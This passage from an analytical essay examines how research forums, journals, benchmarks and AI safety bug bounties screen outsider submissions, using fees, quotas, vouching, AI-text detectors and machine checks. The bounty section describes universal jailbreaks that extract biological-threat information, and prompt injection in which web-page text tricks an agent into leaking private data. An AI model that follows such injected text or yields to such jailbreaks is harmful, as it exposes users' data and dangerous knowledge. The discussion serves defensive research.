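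In one week in 2026, two new users asked for help with posting because Claude had told them it needed to talk to its creators. Raemon, a moderator, was fairly confident that this was role-play, but thought that a model might one day really be trying to make contact. A moderator who had already rejected a hundred such messages would find it hard to take the next one seriously.

LessWrong reduces the harm from wrong rejections by publishing the posts it rejects, usually with a reason, so that anyone can look for mistakes. An author can also submit the work elsewhere, although arXiv now asks newcomers for an endorsement and ICLR limits how many papers they can submit.

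### Whether outsiders have given up

None of these figures shows that honest outsiders have stopped applying or posting. Applications to MATS have grown, and a low acceptance rate is unlikely to deter many people from filling in a first form that MATS estimates takes one or two hours. Outsiders are more likely to stop submitting to LessWrong, where they may spend weeks on a post before learning whether anyone will read it.

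Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026, which is weak evidence that the best applicants were not leaving the applicant pool. MATS admits only a small fraction of applicants, so it could lose many good ones before mentors noticed. Mentors may also compare fellows with each other rather than with earlier cohorts.

MATS's analysis recommends recording when returning applicants last applied and how far they got, which would show whether strong candidates who narrowly missed a place come back. LessWrong could check whether authors whose first posts it approved before ChatGPT's release are still writing, and how many rejected authors submit a second post. Specialists could estimate how many sound arguments LessWrong turns away by reading a random sample of rejected posts without knowing what the moderators had decided.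 Because the log is public, people outside LessWrong could run that test.

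## AI evaluation: benchmarks, leaderboards and bounties that take public submissions

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do and how safely they behave. The people who run them often ask outsiders for test questions, code, results and reports of flaws. Specialists can check much of this work by running it, which they can't do with a forum post about how future AI might behave. But a mistake they miss can distort the score of every system tested afterwards.

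### What outsiders send

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by their scores. Few organisers publish how long their checks take, so the last column of this table is approximate.

| Contribution | What a check involves | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | See whether current models fail it, then have an expert work out the answer | Minutes of computer time, then minutes to hours of expert time |
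| Task environment (a setting, such as a computer with files and tools, in which an AI agent works) | Run agents in it and read the logs to see why they fail | Computer time, plus hours of reading |
| Evaluation code | Run it and compare a model's score with the published one | Often under $100 of model use, plus a reviewer's time |
| Leaderboard result | Run the system's saved answers through the scoring program | Mostly computer time |
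| Report of a flaw in a model | Repeat the attack and grade what the model produces | Minutes to repeat, longer if grading needs a specialist |

Running a test twice can show that it gives the same score each time, but not that its official answers are right. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the scoring program will mark down a model that answers correctly every time. The contributor and the reviewer lose little from this, but it harms people who rely on the score to choose a model or judge how capable it is, most of whom never saw the question.

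### Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answers

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from questions meant to have definite answers but be too hard for AI models. The two organizations offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

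Each question first went to several leading models, and human reviewers saw only the questions that the models failed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, then to 2,500 public questions and a private set. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but according to The Decoder, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

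The first step saved reviewers from reading tens of thousands of easy questions, but it also favoured questions with wrong answers. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had wrong answers, and that all of them got past the models. They would make up 16% of the questions that reached reviewers, and only about one in six questions with correct answers would have got that far. A careless contributor therefore had better odds than a careful one, whereas good and bad cars in Akerlof's market sell at the same price.

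FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, used an AI agent and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos links the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question for it to be accepted. HLE's organisers then did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

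In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions on the exam, judging 668 correct as released, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unsettled. Some repairs changed only the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so these counts don't mean that most of the official answers were wrong. On questions whose wording or answer changed, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Scores on the whole exam rose by about a quarter as much, which implies that these questions made up roughly a quarter of it.

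| Model | Score on the original HLE | Score after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

No model overtook another after the repairs, but some of the gaps between them changed a lot. Qwen3-Max led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.1 points on the original exam and by 1.8 after the repairs. Someone choosing between the two could have mistaken errors in the exam for a real difference in ability. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen3-Max gained slightly less from the repairs than the average model, so there is no sign that they favoured it.

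The errors also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE state how confident they are in each answer, and the organisers had concluded that models were often confidently wrong. But GPT-5.2 had been confident and right on some of the questions whose wording or answer was later changed. Across all the changed questions, its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

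Paying an expert $100 to spend an hour on each public question would have cost $250,000, half the prize money. That might not have been enough for the hardest questions, since Zhai and colleagues still left more than a quarter of the exam unsettled. The original version, the repaired version and a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions vetted by FutureHouse are all available. Phan and colleagues also credit contributors to a continuing version called HLE-Rolling.

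Some newer benchmarks check contributions more closely. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions from a workshop. Several contributors found their own mistakes by writing out solutions, and all contributors could then inspect one another's questions. The authors also had to review any question that no model had solved, since wrong answers are most likely there. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a benchmark that ties bonuses to double-blind expert reviews.

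### Inspect Evals opens a register

Inspect Evals is a shared collection of evaluation code for Inspect AI, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its users include the institute, its American counterpart and the independent evaluator METR, according to the project's funding appeal on Manifund. In an earlier call for contributions, the institute said more than a dozen people had already added evaluations.

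*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers checked new code. The maintainers ran a leading model and investigated if its score differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because researchers often don't publish the exact settings they used. Someone also read the logs to check that models weren't failing because of a broken tool or passing by exploiting a loophole. The maintainers had to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changed.

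Full runs can be expensive, so contributors often tested only 10–20% of an evaluation or spent at most $100. If 5 of 500 tasks are broken, a random sample of 50 has about a 59% chance of missing all five. If they are missed, everyone who later uses the evaluation gets the faulty tasks. Abbas and colleagues warn that errors in a widely used collection could spread through the research community.

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. It had more than 120 by then, and *About the Register* explains that the maintainers could no longer keep so many reliable and compatible with one another in a single package. They had also found that full checks burdened contributors too much. The maintainers don't mention a flood of AI-generated junk, and their rules encourage the use of coding agents, as long as a person reviews and tests the code. The rules also ask contributors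 to answer reviewers' comments in their own words.

Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to a fixed version of it. According to Inspect Evals' guide to the register, automated checks confirm that the file is complete and the code is publicly available. Claude then checks that the description is accurate and the code is set up to run. It also looks for attempts to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency, since users run the code on their own machines. Maintainers can overrule Claude, and authors can appeal.

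Unknown authors can now get their evaluations listed more easily through Inspect Evals' register. The project's older rules, in its *Technical Contribution Guide*, favour work from major AI companies, academic groups and well-known evaluators, and generally exclude evaluations that an individual has designed without outside publication or adoption. The register doesn't enforce these rules, but a listing there is weaker evidence of quality. The project plans to show users which standards each evaluation meets so that they can decide for themselves.

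This relieves the maintainers but may increase the total work. If a maintainer's full check takes 10 hours, and 50 users each spend 2 hours checking the same evaluation, the total rises to 100 hours. Users who skip the check may rely on a faulty score.

### SWE-bench limits who can enter

The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in open-source software. Entrants run their own systems and send in the resulting code changes with logs and a record of the system's reasoning. Each project's automated tests show whether a change works, so the organisers don't have to trust an entrant's reported score.

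Leaderboard organisers who run the tests themselves still need to know how a system produced its code changes. If someone had shown it the solutions in advance, it could get a perfect score, and the organisers would get the same result. Most entries on the main leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified, came from companies, and entrants didn't have to reveal their methods.

Since 18 November 2025, the Verified and Multilingual leaderboards have accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*. This excludes large AI companies, unknown start-ups and any independent programmer, even one who has built an excellent system and published all the code. Open code already lets other people rerun the system and look for cheating, so the extra requirements mostly reduce the number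 of entries the organisers have to examine. Peer review could also delay an entry by months.

SWE-bench also runs a leaderboard called Bash Only, which tests every model in the same simple environment. This makes comparisons between models fairer, and entrants can't raise a score by tuning the software around a model. But it also means outsiders can't use the leaderboard to show they have built better software around an existing model.

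### Bounties for flaws in AI models

AI companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model produce material its developer has tried to block. The companies are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful questions that it shouldn't answer. Anthropic began the programme by invitation in 2024 and planned to open it more widely later. It now reviews applications all year, but participants still need an invitation.

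OpenAI has a similar programme for biological risks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 and took applications from April to June. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent but private, with rolling applications and a non-disclosure agreement. For comparison, OpenAI's bounty for ordinary software flaws now pays up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

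A false report of a universal jailbreak should take only minutes to dismiss, because the company can try the prompt on its own questions, whereas a false report to curl could occupy several people for hours. Grading a successful jailbreak takes longer, since someone has to judge whether the answers are accurate and detailed enough to be dangerous. Because false reports are quick to dismiss, the application process is probably meant more to preserve secrecy than to keep out junk. It limits who sees the harmful questions and who learns that a particular jailbreak works.

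OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, which mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents. For example, text on a web page might trick someone's agent into leaking their private data. OpenAI (2026) requires such an attack to work at least half the time and excludes jailbreaks.

The 50% rule makes reports much easier to check, but it also excludes some dangers. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If it works 5% of the time, a reviewer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Rarely successful attacks can still do harm because an attacker can also try 59 times, or send the same trap to thousands of people. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for a much lower threshold.

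The post also reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six safety reports, and that recent payments averaged $250. According to the post, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But perhaps few people know about the programme, or OpenAI is defining valid reports too narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it has accepted or rejected.

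Other companies offer less to people who find jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed no bounty at DeepSeek and noted that Google's programme excluded jailbreaks. Contests also pay people who find them. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest for breaking the safeguards of leading companies' models, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

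### Restrictions and independent scrutiny

There are good reasons to restrict who can contribute evaluations. One bad evaluation can mislead many people, and a small team can't check every submission thoroughly. Established researchers usually publish results that reviewers can compare with their own, and their reputations suffer if the work turns out to be wrong. Evaluation code from a stranger could also contain malware, and a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon.

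Restricting contributions to known laboratories could give AI companies too much influence over how others test their models. The *Technical Contribution Guide* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as examples of credible sources. Their staff know a lot about evaluation, but they may overlook a problem with their own models or prefer not to draw attention to it. The guide also lists academic groups and independent evaluators such as METR, so critics can contribute too, though mainly those who already have a reputation.

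These rules exclude some capable outsiders, but there seems to be no evidence that junk submissions had already driven such people away from evaluation work, or that large amounts of AI-generated junk led to the rules.

Private bounties limit independent scrutiny more than the other restrictions do. The company chooses the testers, decides what counts as a success and controls what the testers can publish. Participants in Anthropic's program can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but afterwards it prevents other researchers from judging how serious the flaw was. Accepting more applicants wouldn't solve this if they all had to sign the same agreement. The EA Forum post suggests that companies publish examples of reports they accepted and rejected, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

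Researchers at FutureHouse and Alibaba could find the mistakes in HLE because anyone could read its questions and answers. A benchmark that accepts questions only from known experts can therefore still get independent scrutiny if it publishes the questions and answers. Publishing them also makes it easier for AI companies to train on them, so HLE's organisers keep a private set, which outsiders can't check for wrong answers.

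## Fees, quotas, vouching and automated checks: whom each turns away

Every gate that stops junk submissions also stops some honest ones, so a gate that is justified when junk is plentiful may not be worth keeping when junk declines. Suppose a gate blocks 90% of junk and 10% of honest work. If a channel receives 900 junk submissions and 60 honest ones, the gate blocks 810 junk submissions and 6 honest ones, or 135 junk submissions for each honest one. If junk falls to 40 submissions, the gate still blocks 6 honest ones but only 36 junk ones, or 6 junk submissions for each honest one.

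It also matters who those six people are. Each gate requires something that people who send junk are supposed to lack, so it also turns away honest people who lack it.

| Gate | What a sender needs | Junk that still gets through | Honest people most likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Money | Papers from mills, or from authors whose employers pay | Authors without funding |
| Quota | An unused slot | The first few papers under each name | Productive authors and supervisors of large groups |
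| Vouching or a track record | An acquaintance or a past success | Junk from established authors and their friends | Newcomers and outsiders |
| AI-text detector | Prose that looks human | Junk that people wrote or disguised | Honest authors who use AI |
| Check that a machine can run | A demonstration, test or formal proof | Correct work that doesn't matter | People who can't put a real finding in that form |

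### Fees

Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that take unsolicited papers charge a submission fee. The 113 include 34 of the top 50 journals but only one of the bottom 50, and their median fee is about $143. Most of these fees predate generative AI. Among 66 journals with records from 2019, 23 had raised an existing fee by July 2026, but only one had introduced a new fee.

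Some newer fees are a response to the volume of submissions. *California Management Review* began charging on 1 September 2026, citing a sharp increase in manuscripts that its submission caps had failed to control. APPAM, the association behind the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, announced a fee for nonmember authors of $100, or $40 for students. It cites rising submissions, rising costs and falling royalties.

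In Fourie's model, an author pays a submission fee if the attempt is worth more to them than the fee. Fourie points out that this selects the authors who value the attempt most, and they may not have the best papers. Suppose publishing in one journal is worth $10,000 more to an author than publishing in the next journal down the ranking. With a 20% chance of acceptance, the attempt is worth $2,000. If waiting months for a decision reduces that value by $1,900, the attempt is worth only $100, and a $143 fee deters the author. Someone with a junk paper, a 1% chance of acceptance and no deadline also values the attempt at $100. The fee deters both, though the first paper is twenty times as likely to be accepted.

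Journals try to spare authors with little money in several ways. The Journal of Accounting Research, for example, has charged $750, $500 or $50 since 2023, depending on where the authors live (*News and Updates*, 2022). The lower rates apply only if all the authors live in lower-tier countries, so a researcher who would pay $50 alone pays $750 after adding a co-author from a top-tier country.

*Management Science* introduced a submission fee in August 2025 to help pay for checking data and code (*Submission Fee FAQ*, 2025). Authors can have it waived for any reason by ticking a box, and the journal doesn't verify the reason at that point (*Submission Fee Waivers*). Honest authors without funding can therefore submit for free, but so can a paper mill that is willing to lie.

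Refunds can also weaken a fee. The Accounting Review's *TAR Editorial Policy*, an earlier version of the journal's rules, set the fee at $260 for members of its association and $620 for others. The May 2026 version, The Accounting Review's *Editorial Policy*, adds a refund of half the fee after a desk rejection. This gives the largest expected discount to the people most likely to be desk-rejected, though it seems fair to authors who never get a review. At the $620 rate, an author with a 90% chance of desk rejection expects to pay $341, while one with a 30% chance expects to pay $527. A fee charged only on acceptance would be weaker still, because people with little chance of acceptance could submit without risking any money.

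A fee that deters authors from submitting to one journal may only send their papers to others. If half of rejected authors try another journal each time, up to a limit of five journals, each paper generates 1.94 submissions on average. If they all keep trying, it generates five. A fee at the first journal saves reviewers' time overall only if it makes some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose one that uses fewer reviewers. Fourie has no data on where deterred papers go, so it isn't known how often fees have these effects.

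Fees could also rise with a project's scope. In a simple version of Achim's model with two kinds of researcher, this can again deter weak researchers from imitating strong ones. The model doesn't include honest researchers who have an ambitious project but no money, and they would face the highest fees.

### Why a quota makes authors choose

Steve Lawford, an economist, compares fees with quotas in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. A quota gives every author the same number of submission slots. An author with ten manuscripts and two slots who submits a weak one has to hold back a better one. Authors therefore screen their own manuscripts, and the journal doesn't have to judge them or detect AI.

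In Lawford's model, an author with *M* manuscripts may submit only *K* of them. If *M* is 10, *K* is 2, and the manuscripts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best two average 0.864. If AI lets the author write 20 manuscripts instead, the journal still receives two, but their average rises to 0.929. More manuscripts can't make the selection worse, even if most of them are poor.

Suppose a fee replaces the quota and is set to bring in the same total number of papers. If the fee affects every author equally, each submits everything worth more than 0.8, and the average is 0.9. The fee does better than the quota because an author with four excellent manuscripts can submit all four, and an author with none submits nothing.

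But a fee doesn't affect everyone equally. Suppose half the authors are 15% less sensitive to it than average, perhaps because they have grants, and half are 15% more sensitive. The less sensitive authors submit every paper with a value above 0.68, or 3.2 papers each on average. The others submit only those above 0.92, or 0.8 papers each on average. The average value of submissions drops to 0.864, the same as under the quota. With a larger difference between authors, the quota does better.

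Lawford's general condition compares the cutoffs that the fee creates. If *d* is the value above which an author submits, measured relative to that author's usual standard, the quota does at least as well when

σ² + 2γ ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*) ÷ [*M*²(*M* + 1)]

σ² is the variance of *d* across authors, and γ is the covariance between *d* and the authors' usual standard. The right-hand side measures how much distortion it takes to cancel the fee's flexibility. The fee looks worse if good authors tend to have little money, which makes γ positive, and better if they tend to have large grants, which makes γ negative.

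When authors differ only in their sensitivity to the fee, and the fee doesn't stop anyone from submitting altogether, the condition becomes

CV² ≥ *K* ÷ [(*M* − *K*)(*M* + 1)]

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of fee sensitivity divided by its average. With ten manuscripts and two slots, the critical CV is about 0.151. The actual CV is probably much larger, since a $620 fee is trivial for a professor with a research budget but a serious expense for someone paying out of a student's income. A fee that varies with income, like the *Journal of Accounting Research*'s, makes authors' sensitivities more alike, which strengthens the case for fees.

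As authors write more manuscripts, the fee has to rise to keep the number of submissions the same. No manuscript is worth more than 1 in this model, so the fee can eventually exceed what a sensitive author would pay even for a perfect one. Suppose half of the authors are at least one and a half times as sensitive to the fee as the other half. Once each author has 12 manuscripts, the less sensitive half submit four each and the others submit none. The average quality of submissions is then 0.833, compared with 0.885 under a quota of two per author. With still more manuscripts, this difference shrinks towards zero, but the fee continues to exclude half of the authors.

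Lawford assumes that authors rank their own manuscripts correctly. The best evidence comes from ICML, where Su and colleagues found that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are much worse at judging their chances of acceptance. In a survey at another large computer science conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance when the real rate was about 25%. This overconfidence doesn't affect a quota, because authors only need to know which of their papers is best. But someone who has a model write ten papers and reads none of them has no useful ranking, so a quota reduces how many that person submits without improving their quality.

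### Caps at journals and funders

The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* received 119 submissions in April 2026, compared with 45 to 50 a month in autumn 2023. In July it introduced a cap on submissions per author (JPART, 2026). From January 2027, an author may submit at most three papers in a calendar year, and an author with two desk rejections must wait until the next year to submit again. For 2026, the limits are four papers and three desk rejections. The cap is a one-year pilot that the journal will review in June 2027.

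The cap counts a paper against every listed author. This stops a team from taking turns to submit, as teams can on arXiv, but it also means that one author's papers can block a co-author's. A supervisor who has written papers with four students in one year can submit only three of them. The fourth student has to wait until January, go to another journal or leave the supervisor off the paper. Two quick rejections of papers written with other people could also bar the supervisor from submitting for the rest of the year before a student's paper is ready.

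The Accounting Review allows each author eight first-round submissions in any 24 months, but doesn't count papers that receive an invitation to revise. Successful authors are therefore much less likely to reach the limit. The senior editor can also make exceptions, such as for people who have published in the journal or reviewed for it, which a prolific newcomer won't have done.

Funders have a similar problem. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a limit of six applications per principal investigator per year, after finding that one investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Most researchers write fewer than six a year, so the limit is most likely to affect honest scientists whose whole salary depends on grants and who apply often because most applications fail.

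None of these limits controls how many people submit, so ten thousand newcomers could each submit one unchecked paper without exceeding any cap. A limit strict enough to save much reviewing also loses some good work. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the papers authors dropped under a two-paper limit were on average 0.45 standard deviations worse than those they kept, but they included some of the best.

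### Vouching and track records

An endorsement from someone reliable can save an expert hours, because the endorser has already done some of the checking. But people can vouch only for those they know, who are mostly colleagues, students and friends of colleagues. Work may therefore lack an endorsement because it is bad, or only because its author lives far from anyone who could give one.

Holding endorsers responsible for the people they endorse makes it harder for honest strangers to get endorsed. Suppose an endorser gains 1 unit of satisfaction from helping an honest newcomer but loses 100 if the newcomer sends junk. Endorsing is worthwhile only if the chance of junk is below about 1%. The endorser may be that sure about a former student, but not about a stranger who writes a polite email, particularly now that a model can write the email. If endorsers lose nothing when they are wrong,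 they can endorse strangers freely, but their endorsements carry little information.

People also have reason to trade endorsements, which take little effort to give and are valuable to receive. A researcher can endorse a colleague's student in return for the same favour, or lend their name to a paper in return for a place on its author list, as ICLR's rule for newcomers encourages. Paper mills could sell endorsements just as they sell authorships. These trades help well-connected people who submit junk as much as well-connected honest ones, and they exclude honest outsiders who have nothing to offer in return or who refuse to trade.

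Accepting work only from an institution's members works like a standing endorsement, and it holds down volume. Fourie compared economics papers on arXiv with the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation that restricts its series to its affiliates. In the year to June 2026, arXiv's economics papers grew by about 32%, while the bureau's series stayed roughly flat. The comparison doesn't show how much of arXiv's growth was junk, or how many good papers by non-affiliates the bureau's rule kept out.

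Requiring a past success means that submitters don't need a personal contact, but nobody starts with a past success. The requirement may not improve selection much either. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a rule that at least one author must have had a paper accepted before, the share of accepted papers from the bottom half rose slightly, from 10.4% to 11.3%. The conference still had the same number of places to fill, so it replaced each good paper the rule kept out with the next one on the reviewers' list. A real rule might do better, since the simulation contains no junk.

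### Detectors of AI text

Early AI-text detectors often flagged the work of people writing in a second language as AI-generated. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but they were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

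The best detectors have since become much more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that, on medium-length and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human writing. The error rate can still be higher for one group than the average, and both studies predate the latest models. A channel that relies on a detector should test it on text its own contributors wrote before ChatGPT's release, and count errors separately for people writing in a second language.

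Even a rare error affects many people on a large channel. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written paper in 1,000, and a server receives 30,000 such papers a month, the detector will flag the work of about 30 honest authors every month. These authors have no easy way to prove that they wrote it themselves.

Even a perfect detector could show only that a model wrote a paragraph, not whether anyone checked the claims in it. The table gives an idea of the harm from relying on detectors. It shows what would have happened if *Organization Science* had rejected every paper above a given AI score, based on the 4,715 papers it received after ChatGPT's release.

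| Papers rejected | Number | Of these, papers that editors actually invited authors to revise | Other papers stopped for each invited one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score above 70% | 473 | about 15 | 30 |
| AI score above 30% | 1,190 | about 55 | 21 |
| AI score above 15% | 1,961 | about 156 | 12 |
| A random selection | any | about 10% | 9 |

The other papers weren't all bad, since the journal rejects plenty of careful work. The table shows that the trade-off worsens quickly as the threshold falls. At 15%, the detector would have been only slightly better than rejecting papers at random. A high score justifies a closer look, which is how Clarkesworld uses its own check, but it is a poor reason to reject a paper.

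A detector also gives people who send junk a reason to disguise it. They can run the text through another program until it passes, whereas an honest author who sees nothing wrong with getting help from a model may not think to hide it.

### Ignoring polish

Reviewers could instead stop giving credit for good prose. Bichler and Gopal study this in a model where authors divide their effort between substance and polish, and reviewers reward both. They compare a journal with a platform that only runs technical checks. If the aim is to encourage substance, the journal does better only when

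*t* < κ ÷ ρ

where *t* is the weight that reviewers put on polish relative to substance, κ is the cost of polish, and ρ is how strongly polish and substance compete for an author's time. Suppose *t* is 1.5, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The limit is 2, so the journal helps. If AI halves the cost of polish, the limit drops to 1, and the same reviewers now draw effort away from substance without having changed their behaviour.

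In the model, reviewers trying to predict quality still give weight to polish even when everyone can produce it easily. Abler authors produce more of both polish and substance, so polish remains a sign of ability among honest papers. In one example, polish becomes easier to produce as its cost parameter falls from 2 to 0.3, and the weight reviewers give it rises from 0.03 to 0.45. The gain in substance from a firm commitment to ignore polish rises about a hundredfold. A journal that makes this commitment loses some accuracy, though less if reviewers read carefully.

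Reviewers seem to reward presentation. In 150,634 reviews for ICLR from 2024 to 2026, Bichler and Gopal found that higher presentation scores went with higher overall ratings, even after controlling for soundness and contribution scores. In 2024 and 2025, this link was about 40% as strong as the link between contribution scores and overall ratings. Some of this is reasonable, because a clear paper is easier to assess.

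Editors can use a review form that asks for the contribution and the evidence before any overall verdict, though they can't order reviewers to ignore good writing. The form should help honest authors who write awkward English, whom fees, vouching and detectors tend to hurt.

A journal that stops rewarding polish may also lose some honest authors, who like being rewarded for something easy to supply. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers that are valid but trivial. While it rewards polish, 60 honest authors submit, and reviewers accept trivial papers as readily as honest ones. Honest work then makes up 60 out of 160, or 38%, of what it accepts. After it stops, only 55 honest authors submit, but reviewers accept trivial papers half as often as honest ones. The 100 trivial papers then count as 50, so the honest share rises to 55 out of 105, or 52%, and acceptance becomes a better sign of honest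 work.

In Bichler and Gopal's model, the least able honest authors leave first, because they gain least from the journal but wait as long as everyone else for its decision. The order is reversed in Akerlof's car market, where the owners of the best cars leave first. A fall in honest submissions after a rule change therefore doesn't prove that the change was a mistake, since those who left may be the least able authors.

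Their advice has an exception when junk is common and more polished than honest work. Reviewers may then do better by counting polish against a paper. This would punish honest authors who used a model to tidy their English, so a journal would need good evidence about its own submissions before trying it.

### Checks that machines can run

The gates described so far screen the sender or the writing. A contributor can also make the claim itself quicker for everyone to check, and this works regardless of who the contributor is.

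A project can require each report of a security flaw to include a reproducible exploit, a small program that triggers the flaw when a maintainer runs it on an isolated machine. If the program doesn't trigger the flaw, the maintainer can send the report back in minutes instead of studying the code for hours. The project can also require each code change to include a test that fails before the change and passes after it. A newcomer with no reputation can supply either one, and AI makes both easier to write.

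Such evidence can still mislead. An exploit may contain its own faulty copy of the code it is supposed to attack, or make a program crash in a way no attacker could use. When a model writes both the change and the test, both may rest on the same wrong assumption about what the program should do. Some honest people also can't meet the requirement. An experienced programmer may notice a dangerous line of code without knowing how to exploit it, and a user may see a fault that appears once a month and that they can't reproduce on demand. A project could put such reports in a slower queue instead of refusing them.

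Mathematics has the most complete automated check. Lean is a program that checks each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whoever wrote it. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the author's description of it and that the assumptions are reasonable.

Bichler and Gopal's paper includes proofs in Lean, a formal proof checker, for selected algebraic steps, including parts of two of its three main theorems. Its other results rest on written arguments or numerical calculation. Someone who trusts Lean completely must still decide whether real authors and reviewers behave like those in the model. Requiring formal proofs would also exclude mathematicians who don't know Lean or whose subject isn't yet in its library, although AI can now do much of the translation into Lean.

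A checked proof shows that a result is correct, but not that it deserves attention. Anyone can produce endless true statements by changing the numbers in a known theorem. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed submissions from valid but trivial ones, and point out that technical checks stop only the flawed ones. Suppose a journal receives 100 flawed papers and 300 trivial ones. Catching another 10% of each would remove 10 flawed papers and 30 trivial ones from the queue. The difference could be larger if people who send trivial papers are more easily discouraged than those who send flawed ones. As AI makes fewer technical errors, the trivial share grows and technical checks do less to shorten the queue.

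AI might also help judge importance. Fourie cites two studies, one in economics and one in finance, in which language models could separate stronger papers from weaker ones. In the economics study, the models' scores changed when the author's name and institution were visible. In the finance study, institution had little effect, but the models rated the very best papers conservatively. AI triage could therefore disadvantage unknown authors, though hiding names would help prevent this. It may also undervalue exceptional work, which is harder to fix.

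A shorter queue is not enough to show that triage works. If triage removes 30% of the junk but 40% of the honest work, a channel with 60 honest submissions and 900 junk ones is left with 36 honest and 630 junk. Reviewers have 294 fewer submissions to read, but the honest share has fallen from 6.3% to 5.4%. Editors would notice the time saved, but they would miss the loss of honest work unless they sampled the rejections.
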